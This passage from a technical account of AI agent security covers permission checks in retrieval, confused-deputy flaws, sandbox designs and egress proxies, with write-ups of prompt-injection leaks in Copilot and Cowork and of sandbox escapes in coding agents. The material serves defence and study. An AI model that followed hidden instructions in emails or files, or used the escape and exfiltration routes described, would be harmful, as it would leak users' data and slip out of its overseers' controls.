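File rules and mounts protect one computer, but an office assistant mostly reads mail, shared documents and web pages stored on other machines. The services that store them control what each account may open, and the assistant normally can't change those permissions. This protection fails if the assistant gets the text by a route that skips the permission check, or passes the check using the wrong person's account.

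### From a document to the context

A company may have millions of documents, far more than fit in a model's context. Many office assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds a few relevant passages for each question an employee asks, such as "How much parental leave do I get?"

1. Before anyone asks anything, software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It stores these lists in an index.
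2. When the question arrives, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. Many systems also look for matching keywords.
3. The software puts the best few matches into the context with the question.
4. The model uses them to write an answer.

The search in step 2 ranks passages by relevance, which has nothing to do with permission, as Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, point out. A confidential memo about plans to cut parental leave could be the closest match. Write D for the collection of documents, q for the question, u for the user, θ for the minimum relevance and P for the access policy. Secure retrieval should then return only

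{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}.

When Arceo and Narsing tested a shared store whose search had no permission check, it returned another customer's data in 98–100% of probes. That is about what one would expect without the check, so it doesn't indicate how often commercial products leak data.

The check has to come before step 3, because once a passage is in the context, only the model's judgement keeps it out of the answer. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may leak anything it receives.

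Software can apply the check during the search or just after it. If it fetches the ten closest passages and then discards nine because they belong to other departments and the employee may not read them, the model gets only one, even if the employee's own documents contain several good passages ranked lower. According to Arceo and Narsing, filtering after the search still prevents leaks but misses more of the relevant documents as the collection grows. They recommend databases that can restrict a search to permitted documents.

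*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, is more critical of late checks. It cites work by Namboothiri in which systems that fetched passages before checking permissions exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of basic queries. The disagreement may come from what happens between the search and the check. If a second model ranks or condenses the passages before the filter runs, that model has already received text the user isn't allowed to read. Namboothiri argues, as summarised in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), that authorisation must come before any learned component.

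Developers also forget checks. If an agent has n tools that query m tables of customer data, there can be as many as n × m places to leave out the condition that limits results to the right customer, according to *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026). That is 600 places for 20 tools and 30 tables. Leaving out the condition causes no error message, and the answer may contain another customer's records. The proposed remedy is to have the database apply the condition. The agent's account can access only filtered versions of the tables, so a tool that omits the condition can't bypass the filter. This requires changing a live database, which the team building the agent may not have the authority to do.

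Even a check in the database depends on accurate permission records. If an index keeps its own copy of the permissions, an employee may still be able to search a folder after losing access to it. Passages retrieved earlier in a long conversation also stay in the context after the employee loses access, unless the software checks them again. Results get worse when software has to infer permissions from the text. Liu and colleagues describe an AI filter based on users' roles that did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter. Another filter caught only about 74% of confidential material when the question didn't name the project.

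### Whose permission counts

The simplest way to build an office assistant is to give it one account that can read everything and let every employee use it. The document store then approves every request because the account has access, even when the employee asking does not. This is the confused deputy problem again. Unless other code checks what that employee may see, the model has to do it.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well models do this job. Each of its 100 main tasks has two versions, one in which company records show that the requester is authorised and one in which they show that the requester isn't. An agent passes only if it completes the authorised task and does no harm in the unauthorised one, so an agent that refuses everything fails. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs.

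Most of the violations happened before the agent made its decision. In one example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and may open the recipient's bank details only after confirming that the company has verified them. If the agent fetches the payment policy and the bank details together and then discovers that verification failed, it has already read a confidential record, even if it correctly refuses to pay. Premature reads like this made up 78.3% of the violations in unauthorised cases, while wrong decisions made on sufficient evidence made up 9.3%. The two versions of Gemini 4 read protected records too early in about a third of these cases. The two versions of GPT-6.2 rarely did so, but refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

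Zhao and Lin chose and revised these tasks partly by trying them on models, so the scores probably understate how well agents handle ordinary office work. On 12 separate tasks with restricted records, the four models tested passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of the time. When the researchers told them which checks to perform, each model passed at least 97.2% of the time. But a document store that checks the requester would have refused the early read without those instructions, and Zhao and Lin present the model's judgement as an addition to technical enforcement.

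Checking only the permissions of the person who asks isn't always enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. Alice is allowed to read her company's revenue figures, so the assistant can retrieve them. But Bob will read the reply, and a hidden instruction in his email could make the assistant include a figure in disguise, for example as the date of a proposed meeting, which Alice might not notice when she reviews the draft.

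The researchers, who work at Microsoft, propose that a passage d may enter the context only if

P(u, d) = permit for every participant u.

If the permissions are correct, no instruction in Bob's email can extract a retrieved document that Bob isn't allowed to read. But this restriction makes the tool much less useful when Bob works outside the company, because he may have access to almost none of its documents and may lack access to the ones Alice needs to answer him. Where Alice reviews each draft, Bhatt and colleagues would let her approve an exception, but the protection then depends on another approval prompt.

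Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule for fine-tuning, in which a company continues a model's training on its own documents. Under this rule, people could use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it. Retrieval can leave a document out for one user, but training mixes all the documents into the same model, and no filter can reliably determine which of them an answer came from. Adding documents can make the model more useful but reduce the number of people who may use it. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, a service for training models on company data, uses an early version of this approach.

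### Old sharing that search makes visible

An assistant can reveal a salary list even when every permission check works, because employees can often open files they have never heard of. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot draws only on content the current user may access, but that can include a folder someone shared with the whole company years ago because that was easier than listing the right people. Few employees would find the folder by browsing, but a search by meaning can find a file in it without the file's name. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about Copilot customers who found that it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails.

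A software update can't fix this problem, called oversharing, because the software is correctly applying the permissions the company set. Microsoft advises administrators to find the riskiest sites on SharePoint (its document-sharing service), temporarily limit Copilot's access to them, and then correct the permissions. Restricted Content Discovery, one temporary measure, hides chosen sites from Copilot, but employees who already have access can still open the files themselves.

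### Two faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Two well-documented faults in Copilot were not caused by oversharing. The security company Aim Security found the first, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that an attacker only had to send the user an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot could then follow them, search the user's internal files and disclose what it found, without the user clicking anything. All the emails, spreadsheets and chats available to Copilot were potentially at risk.

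Copilot could read this material because it was working for a user who had access, so a check on the user's identity would have approved the reads. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, blamed a design in which agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found further problems in May, so Aim waited until June to publish. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers, so customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no known exploitation. A later flaw, SearchLeak, also used prompt injection, combined with ordinary web weaknesses. It exposed emails and authentication codes before Microsoft patched it, according to the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft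 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026).

A more direct way to limit such attacks is to keep email from outside senders out of the model's context. Microsoft (2026) announced a setting that does this when Copilot gathers material for an answer. It planned a preview for June 2026 but has postponed general release to early 2027. A sales team might find the setting hard to use, since much of its work is answering outside email.

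The second fault involved sensitivity labels, marks such as "Confidential" on files and emails. A company can set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with a chosen label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite such policies. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) says Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent mail may include whole threads, including messages the user received. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

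According to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the folders belonged to the users who asked. But these companies had set the policy to keep labelled mail away from Copilot, and it didn't. This was a failure of complete mediation, and no attacker was involved.

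Even when a policy works, Copilot can reveal that a confidential email exists. When the author at Office365ITPros tested a policy after the fix, Copilot refused to disclose the contents of a confidential email about an invented project but confirmed that it had found the email.

### Tokens and scopes

Assistants usually reach a user's accounts on other services with an access token. The user signs in to the mail service, for example, and approves a list of scopes, the service's named permissions. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the assistant's software sends with each request. The assistant doesn't need the user's password, and the service checks every request against the token's scopes.

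Many access tokens expire after about an hour, but the software often also holds a longer-lasting token that it can exchange for new ones until someone revokes it. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. It offers much less protection if an attacker takes control of the agent through text the agent reads, because the agent may need only a few seconds to copy a mailbox and can keep renewing its access.

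A mail service defines its scopes once for every app that connects to it, so they cover general functions rather than individual tasks. It can offer "read mail" or "send mail", but not "find my flight confirmation", because it doesn't receive the user's request to the assistant. To find one confirmation, the assistant may therefore get permission to read every message, including login codes and medical letters. It may keep that permission long after finding the confirmation. MiniScope chooses among a service's scopes but can't narrow them.

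Some services offer narrower permissions. Google Drive, for example, has a scope that covers only files the user opens or creates with the app. A company can also put a proxy between the agent and the mail service. The proxy holds the real token and allows only certain searches, but someone has to write its policy for each task.

In Claude Cowork, Anthropic gives the virtual machine only a single-session token with reduced permissions. This token can be revoked without cancelling the user's own access.

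### Connectors

Many agents reach mail, documents and databases through MCP servers, often called connectors. A company can audit a connector by reading its code and checking it for malware, but the audit doesn't cover the content the connector later fetches. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its checks, works correctly, and still loads a stranger's instructions into the model's context because they were in a project's README.

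An audit can also go out of date. The company can keep a local connector on one version so that its code doesn't change, but a remote connector runs on its supplier's servers, and the supplier can change it after the company approves it. Anthropic continues to review the connectors in its directory, and recommends treating any others as untrusted and testing them with made-up data first.

Anthropic also favours scanning the results of network tools before they enter the context. Scanning adds delay and misses some attacks, but checking the logs later may reveal nothing, because if a poisoned result makes the agent send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. Limits on the connector are firmer. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete the customer records, whatever it finds there, although it can still disclose them.

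### Whether an agent should have its own identity

When an agent deletes a shared document using its user's token, the service's log may show that the user deleted it. An agent with its own identity would have its own entries in logs and access lists, and an administrator could suspend it without locking out the user. The agent could also have fewer permissions than the user, like the second identity that Saltzer and Schroeder suggested.

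But an agent that serves many people under its own identity is a shared account, with the weakness that *DEPUTYBENCH* measured. One way around this is for each request to identify both the agent a and the user u, and for the service to allow only what both may do:

allowed(a, u) = permissions(a) ∩ permissions(u).

A personnel agent could then read salary records when acting for a personnel manager but not when acting for an engineer. It also couldn't read the engineer's design files, because its own permissions don't include them. This works only with services that can check both the agent's identity and the user's, and it still doesn't limit the agent to one task.

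Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's, and suggests the answer may be a blend. In a February 2026 concept paper for its project on the subject, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents, authorise their actions and keep records connecting those actions to the people responsible. For wider governance questions, Anthropic refers companies to guidance on agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's Cyber Security Centre and including the American agency CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

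### Which websites a browser agent may use

A browser agent that works in the user's own browser may not need a connector or a separate token, because the user may already be logged in to their bank, mail account and employer's site. The same-origin policy, which stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data, doesn't restrict the agent in this way.

Google's design for the agent in Chrome, described in December 2025, restores some of this separation. For each task, the browser keeps two lists of origins, which are roughly websites. The agent can read pages from origins on the first list, and can read, click and type on pages from origins on the second. The browser withholds content from unlisted origins, even when it appears in a frame inside a permitted page. If a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe, it might be allowed to read the recipe site but act only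 on the grocer's. An instruction hidden in the recipe could still affect the order, but it shouldn't be able to make the agent read the user's mail.

A separate component decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add to a list. It doesn't receive untrusted page content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. As in Conseca, a fixed check enforces a list that depends on judgement. Chrome also asks the user before the agent signs in with a saved password, completes a purchase or visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks.

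A limit based on origins is too coarse for a site that holds both private data and strangers' text. In webmail, for example, a malicious email shares an origin with the private ones. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts what an agent can do within a site. It checks the requests that the browser sends to the site's server, since a click that changes something on the site normally triggers a request. A rule about the clicks themselves would be fragile, because a button can move or change its label. A map of each site translates the requests into named actions, such as reading a message or deleting a project. The website supplies rules about these actions, a model selects and adapts the rules for the user's task, and a browser extension enforces them.

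In the researchers' tests, ceLLMate blocked several kinds of prompt injection and added very little delay. To use it widely, someone would have to map each website and update the map whenever the site changed. The model can also choose the wrong rules. And if a task requires the agent to post a comment, a rule that allows the comment doesn't keep secrets out of the text.

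## Sandboxes and virtual machines: what they enforce and what lies outside them

Rules about an agent's own tools don't apply to other programs the agent starts from a shell. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to enforce limits in the operating system.

A program can do any calculation in its own memory, but to open a file, start another program or connect to the network, it has to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation methods differ mainly in which component handles that request.

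### Who answers the system call

The lightest sandboxing method adds rules for one program to the ordinary kernel. The rules also cover everything that program starts, so a test script can't escape them by launching a second script. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Seatbelt checks each operation against a profile of what the program may do. Bubblewrap gives the program its own view of the system, with only chosen folders visible and some of those read-only.

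Linux has two further mechanisms that need no administrator rights. Landlock restricts a program to certain folders and network ports, and a seccomp filter blocks whole types of system call. The seccomp filter can't replace Landlock because it receives only the type of call and some raw numbers. One of these may be the memory address of a file name, but the filter can't read the name stored there.

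With all of these, the confined program still makes its requests to the kernel that runs the rest of the machine. A bug in any system call the rules allow could give the program control of the whole computer. Ordinary Docker containers, which package a program with its own files, also share the host's kernel.

Google's gVisor is a program that imitates the Linux kernel. It sits between a container and the real kernel, handling the container's system calls itself and making a much smaller set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the real kernel that those requests can reach. The imitation is imperfect, and Wang and Zheng (2026) note in *Sandlock* that gVisor slows system calls and can cause trouble for build tools that depend on fine details of how Linux behaves.

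A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's, and it controls the guest's virtual disk and network devices. A program that exploits the guest kernel gains control of the guest. To get further, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or access to something the host has shared.

| Method | What it checks | Component that decides | What a flaw there could expose |
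|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, seccomp | Files, network access and system calls of one program and its children | The host's kernel | The whole computer |
| gVisor | All system calls from a container | A second kernel running as a program | The few host functions gVisor may use, and the computer if one of those is also flawed |
| Virtual machine | Memory, virtual devices and shared folders | The hypervisor | The whole computer |

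NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation for agents because they routinely run newly written code, any of which could attack the kernel. It ranks gVisor above the shared-kernel methods but warns that gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic has built products on each of these methods. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a disk that lasts only for the session. The code can't touch the user's computer, so Anthropic's engineers worried mostly about protecting their own systems and isolating customers from one another. The drawback is that the user has no permanent workspace and Claude can't work directly with local files.

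Claude Code uses the operating system's sandbox on the user's machine. The process that determines whether each command is sandboxed has to run outside the sandbox, because some legitimate commands can't work inside it. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command unconfined. It accepted this risk because most Claude Code users are programmers who can read a shell command. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more. When Claude operates other applications through screen control, it also works outside the sandbox, on the user's real desktop.

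Claude Cowork was meant for people who can't judge shell commands, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine. In the first version, the whole agent loop ran inside, and no outside process could grant an exception. This was the strictest of the three designs, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic then moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside.

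Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, updates to the machine broke them, and some had to work with databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a local session now reads and edits files, fetches web pages and runs local connectors directly on the user's computer, subject to permission checks in the application. Anthropic says this change had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code Claude runs. This is a fair argument about code, but the limit on the file tools now depends on Anthropic's application checking each path correctly.

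As of October 2026, Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default, each in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterwards. The agent requests local files through the desktop app, which gives access only to folders the user has connected. Existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork, local session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | gVisor container on a server | Operating-system sandbox | Virtual machine |
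| What runs outside it | Nothing on the user's computer | Agent loop, file tools, network proxy, screen control | Agent loop, file tools, web fetches, local connectors |
| Start-up cost | Starting a container | Very small | Booting a whole machine |
| Must the user understand shell commands? | No | Yes | No |
| Intended limit on damage | The server container | The project folder | The folders the user connects |

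If the virtual machine fails to start, a local Cowork session can't run shell commands until the machine recovers, though the file and web tools keep working. Claude Code, by default, runs shell commands unconfined if its sandbox fails to start.

### A virtual machine with the host's files attached

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Cowork's virtual machine could access only the selected workspace and a settings folder on the host. Two months later the security company Accomplish AI showed that this did not hold for a program with administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* that the Mac's file system was shared with the virtual machine as writable, and only the virtual machine's own permissions kept ordinary programs out of it. A flaw in the Linux kernel let an ordinary program gain administrator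 rights. The agent could then read and change files all over the Mac, including private keys and cloud credentials, without any permission prompt. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed.

The host had shared the files, so the hypervisor did not fail by passing them along. The rule that should have hidden them was inside the part of the system an attacker could take over. Anthropic had said that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel and would keep working even if an agent gained administrator rights in the guest. Judging by Accomplish AI's evidence, the limit on access to the Mac's files was not one of those two.

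Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no specific patch, according to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*. A fix for the Linux flaw was released in mid-June, and the switch to cloud sessions avoids this route by default. Accomplish AI advises people who still run Cowork locally to limit what the host shares with the virtual machine.

Anthropic also rejected a report about Cowork for Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a chain of flaws that let an attacker run commands as administrator inside the sandbox, escape the isolation layer and remove the network restrictions. Anthropic replied that an attacker would first need to run code on the user's computer. That objection is reasonable for the user's own files, which such an attacker can usually read already.

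The objection is weaker if a company relies on the virtual machine starting in a known state. NIST's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* describes several versions of Claude Desktop that did not check the contents of the virtual machine disk image before booting it. A program with only the user's ordinary rights could alter the image, and Cowork would boot the altered copy at every later start.

### When outside programs trust the agent's files

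A sandbox can enforce all its rules and still fail to protect the host. Over several months, the security company Pillar found seven boundary failures in four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in almost every case, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote something that a program outside it later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

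This can happen easily in a project folder because other programs act on many of its files. A code editor looks for the project's version of Python and may run it to identify it. The editor also scans the project's Git records and reads settings that list commands to run when certain events occur. Programmers have relied on this automation for years, assuming that a person wrote the settings and colleagues reviewed them. If the agent writes them instead, a program outside the sandbox may act on the agent's text with the user's full permissions. The editor is then a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler was.

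Four of the seven findings were of this kind. They involved hooks (commands triggered by events), a Python environment and Git's records in Cursor, and a list of tasks for the editor in Antigravity. Cursor had rules to protect Git's records, but the rules identified them by path and missed an unusual location.

Another finding was that Antigravity's Seatbelt profile relied on an incomplete denylist. The profile allowed everything it didn't explicitly block, so its designers had to think of every dangerous feature in macOS, and they missed some that could start a program outside the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised denying access by default in 1975.

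Codex let a Git command for viewing past changes run without approval, based on the command's name, because it normally only reads. With certain options, it can have other effects. A safe policy would have to account for the options, the folder and the current settings, which is much harder than keeping a list of names. Claude Code had a similar flaw with "ping".

The last finding affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, and involved a privileged local service. Docker runs a background service that starts containers for other programs and has far more access to the computer than a sandboxed agent should. An agent that can send requests to this service can use it to do things the agent isn't allowed to do itself. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), the flaw in Cursor gave the agent read and write access to the user's home folder on Macs with certain Docker tools installed. The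 record lists a severity score of 7.7 out of 10.

| Cause | Tool | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Hook settings run as code | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Git records run as code | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Python environment run as code | Cursor | Fixed |
| Editor tasks run as code | Antigravity | Valid, but severity lowered; no patch reported in July |
| Incomplete denylist | Antigravity | Valid, but severity lowered; no patch reported in July |
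| Command trusted by name | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a reward for Pillar |
| Privileged local service | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 |

Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that the Docker problem is resolved but does not distinguish between the three tools. NIST's record covers only Cursor.

Google did not patch its two flaws, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. It considered them hard to exploit because a developer would have to fall for a trick or trust a malicious project. That requirement lowers the risk, but not by much, because such carelessness is common. Anthropic says its typical Claude Code user installs software packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

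Pillar sells a product that watches for outside programs acting on files an agent wrote, so it benefits if customers regard this as the main danger. The findings don't depend only on Pillar's word, since Cursor and OpenAI fixed the problems found in their products and Google accepted those found in its own as valid. But Cohen and colleagues go too far when they write that an agent able to write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place". The sandboxes still blocked direct access to the rest of the disk, which stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder there by mistake.

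NVIDIA recommends blocking every write to an agent's configuration files, including those inside the project, and not letting the user approve exceptions in the tool, so a person would have to edit those files by hand. This would have prevented some of the failures, but it would also block some useful work, since programmers ask agents to change a project's settings. It also requires a complete list of the files that can cause code to run, and Cursor's Git rules show how easily such a list can miss one.

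NVIDIA's other proposed remedy is to put the whole editor in the sandbox, along with its hooks, connectors and helper programs. An altered setting could then do no more than the agent itself. A virtual machine that holds only the agent doesn't impose this limit if it shares the project folder with the host, because the editor on the host will still read whatever the agent writes there.

### Code that ran before the trust prompt

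Some of Claude Code's flaws could be exploited before the agent had done anything. When a user opens a new project, the tool asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which code from the project ran before the user could answer. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up and ran a hook it found there, so a programmer who had downloaded the project only to review it would already have run a stranger's command.

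The fault was in the order of steps in ordinary software, so neither a better model nor a stronger sandbox around the agent's commands would have helped. Anthropic changed the order so that Claude Code reads and acts on a project's settings only after the user accepts the prompt. Anthropic also advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as suspiciously as they would a request from the internet.

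Anthropic concludes from its incidents that the weakest part of a system is usually the part its own engineers built. It reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor all held, while its custom additions failed, including the proxy that limited Cowork's network traffic. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Vercel Sandbox, another tool for running agents' code, also had a flaw in its network filter.

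The explanation is plausible, because skilled attackers have tested the standard components for years and their makers have fixed the flaws that were found. But Anthropic published this conclusion in May, before Accomplish AI's report. In the case that report described, a standard component, the Linux kernel, did fail, and Anthropic's decision to share the Mac's files with the guest made serious a failure that would otherwise have been contained. Systems built from well-tested components still need to be designed on the assumption that one of them will fail.

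### What isolation costs

Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker and Watchman, a tool that watches for changed files, as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and suggests running Docker outside it. Letting sandboxed commands contact Docker's background service instead would in effect give them access to the host. A programmer whose tests need Docker therefore has to make an exception to the sandbox or run everything in a separate machine.

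Security features can also interfere with each other. The default security policy in recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, stops bubblewrap from creating its isolated view until an administrator adds an exception. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode that can run inside a Docker container, but Anthropic warns that this mode considerably reduces protection and should be used only where something else provides isolation.

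Isolation also hides the agent from the people who are supposed to watch it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors each computer for suspicious programs and file changes. Cowork's virtual machine appears to that software as a single process whose activity it can't inspect. When corporate security teams asked Anthropic why, the answer was that the barrier that contains the agent also blocks monitoring from outside. EDR software can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on the companies' own computers.

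Anthropic lets administrators export logs of what Cowork did, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company whose rules require it to monitor every computer may therefore be unable to use Cowork. When an agent runs directly on the host, EDR software can see its processes, but Cohen and colleagues point out that if the agent writes a file and a trusted program uses it moments later, this looks like normal activity.

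A long-lived sandbox collects downloaded packages, saved credentials and code from earlier projects, all of which would be useful to an attacker. NVIDIA suggests creating a fresh environment for each task, or rebuilding a virtual machine on a schedule, such as weekly. Frequent rebuilding makes start-up time matter more.

### Sandlock and confinement step by step

Start-up time is one reason Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a sandbox for Linux that combines Landlock and seccomp. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which publishes Sandlock. Wang and Zheng put typical start-up times at about 300 milliseconds for Docker without administrator rights, 200 for gVisor, 100 for Firecracker (a stripped-down virtual machine) and 30 for bubblewrap. On their test computer, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, including 5 for the sandbox itself. The same command took 44 times as long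 in standard Docker.

Running 100 short commands during an agent's task, each in a new sandbox, would take about 0.6 seconds in total with Sandlock and 26 seconds with Docker. That difference is noticeable but not decisive. NVIDIA observes that virtualisation overhead is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model, and a tool can run many commands in one container if it's acceptable for files and other changes from earlier commands to remain.

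Sandlock has the kernel enforce fixed rules, such as which folders a program may read. A separate supervisor process handles decisions that depend on what the program does while running, such as which host it tries to contact. These decisions raise the same timing problem as symbolic links, because the program could change an address after the supervisor approves it and before the kernel uses it. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and using the copy to make the connection itself. It refuses any request it can't check safely.

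This supervision had little effect on speed. The Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as it did with no sandbox, while in Docker it reached about 76% of that speed. When the supervisor handled each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a trivial delay compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a job. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards may not. Sandlock can pause when the test program starts and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn that a command's name is only a hint about when to do this, since hostile code can rename a program, and that the protection comes from withdrawing the access.

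A job can also be split into stages, each with its own limits, with the output of one stage becoming the input of the next. In one example, the first stage is allowed to read a folder of private data and passes on the contents of a single file. The second stage converts that text to capital letters and can't open the folder. An attacker who took over the second stage would get the text of that file but none of the others.

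Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused what its policies required, and it passed all ten. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they don't show how well Sandlock would resist a skilled attacker.

Sandlock can also hold file changes in a separate layer until the user or the agent's software applies or discards them. This is relevant to Pillar's findings because the editor outside the sandbox can't read the changes before they are applied. The reviewer still has to recognise a dangerous setting among the changes, and Sandlock can't take back a message the agent has already sent.

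Like the other shared-kernel methods, Sandlock relies on the host's kernel having no exploitable flaws. Wang and Zheng still recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many customers on one machine. They also leave the design of the stages to the developer, and Sandlock doesn't check the text that passes between stages. If a stage that can read a password includes it in its output, and the next stage has network access, that next stage can send the password off the computer without breaking any of Sandlock's rules.

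## Network limits: how data leaves by permitted routes

To steal a password through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read it and then send it somewhere. File and account permissions limit what the agent can read, while egress control restricts where it can send data over the network.

In an attack like Anthropic's phishing test of February 2026, the outcome depends on which limits are in place:

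| Can the agent read the credentials? | Where can it send data? | What an attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anywhere | The credentials, as in 24 of the 25 runs |
| Yes | Approved sites only | Nothing directly, but the credentials are now in the context and could leave through an approved site |
| No | Anywhere | Everything else the agent can read, such as the company's source code |
| No | Approved sites only | Only what the agent can read and an approved site will accept |

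File limits and network limits each reduce the harm from a gap in the other. A search tool that ignores the file rules does less harm if the agent has nowhere to send what it finds. Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, and keeping home folders and credentials away from them.

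### How an egress proxy works

The simplest network limit turns all access on or off. As of October 2026, this was the only kind available in the permission system of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. An agent that summarises a folder of invoices can work with networking off. But the agent fixing the failing tests may have to download a library, so it needs a limit that allows some sites and blocks others.

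An egress proxy provides this finer control. It is a program that stands between the sandbox and the internet:

1. A program in the sandbox tries to contact a website. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so the request has to go to the proxy.
2. The proxy reads the name of the destination.
3. The proxy looks for that name on an allowlist.
4. If the name is there, the proxy forwards the request. Otherwise it refuses.

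Write h(r) for the destination of request r, and A for the allowlist. The proxy allows r if and only if

h(r) ∈ A.

This is a hard boundary because the model's output can't add names to the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts egress proxies as part of a reference monitor if the checks together cover every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them.

The first step is therefore as important as the list. OpenAI's early Windows prototype for Codex failed at this step because programs could ignore the settings meant to block their connections. Name lookups are another way around a network limit. Before a computer connects to a site, it normally gets the site's numerical address from a directory service, and that request is itself an outgoing message. The 2025 leak in Claude Code used such lookups, so a network limit has to cover both the lookups and the connections that follow.

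Some proxies also manage credentials. Deno Sandbox, a commercial service launched in February 2026, gives the agent's code a placeholder instead of the real key. When the code sends a request to the one site the key is for, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key. Willison helped build three sandbox servers with a similar option, released in November.

### The files that went to another person's account

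Claude Cowork leaked files even though its egress proxy had a correct allowlist. An outside party reported the problem, which Anthropic describes as a risk its engineers had missed.

The allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without calling Claude. The API also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace, and uploaded them to Anthropic using that key. The proxy let the upload through because Anthropic was on its list of permitted destinations, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

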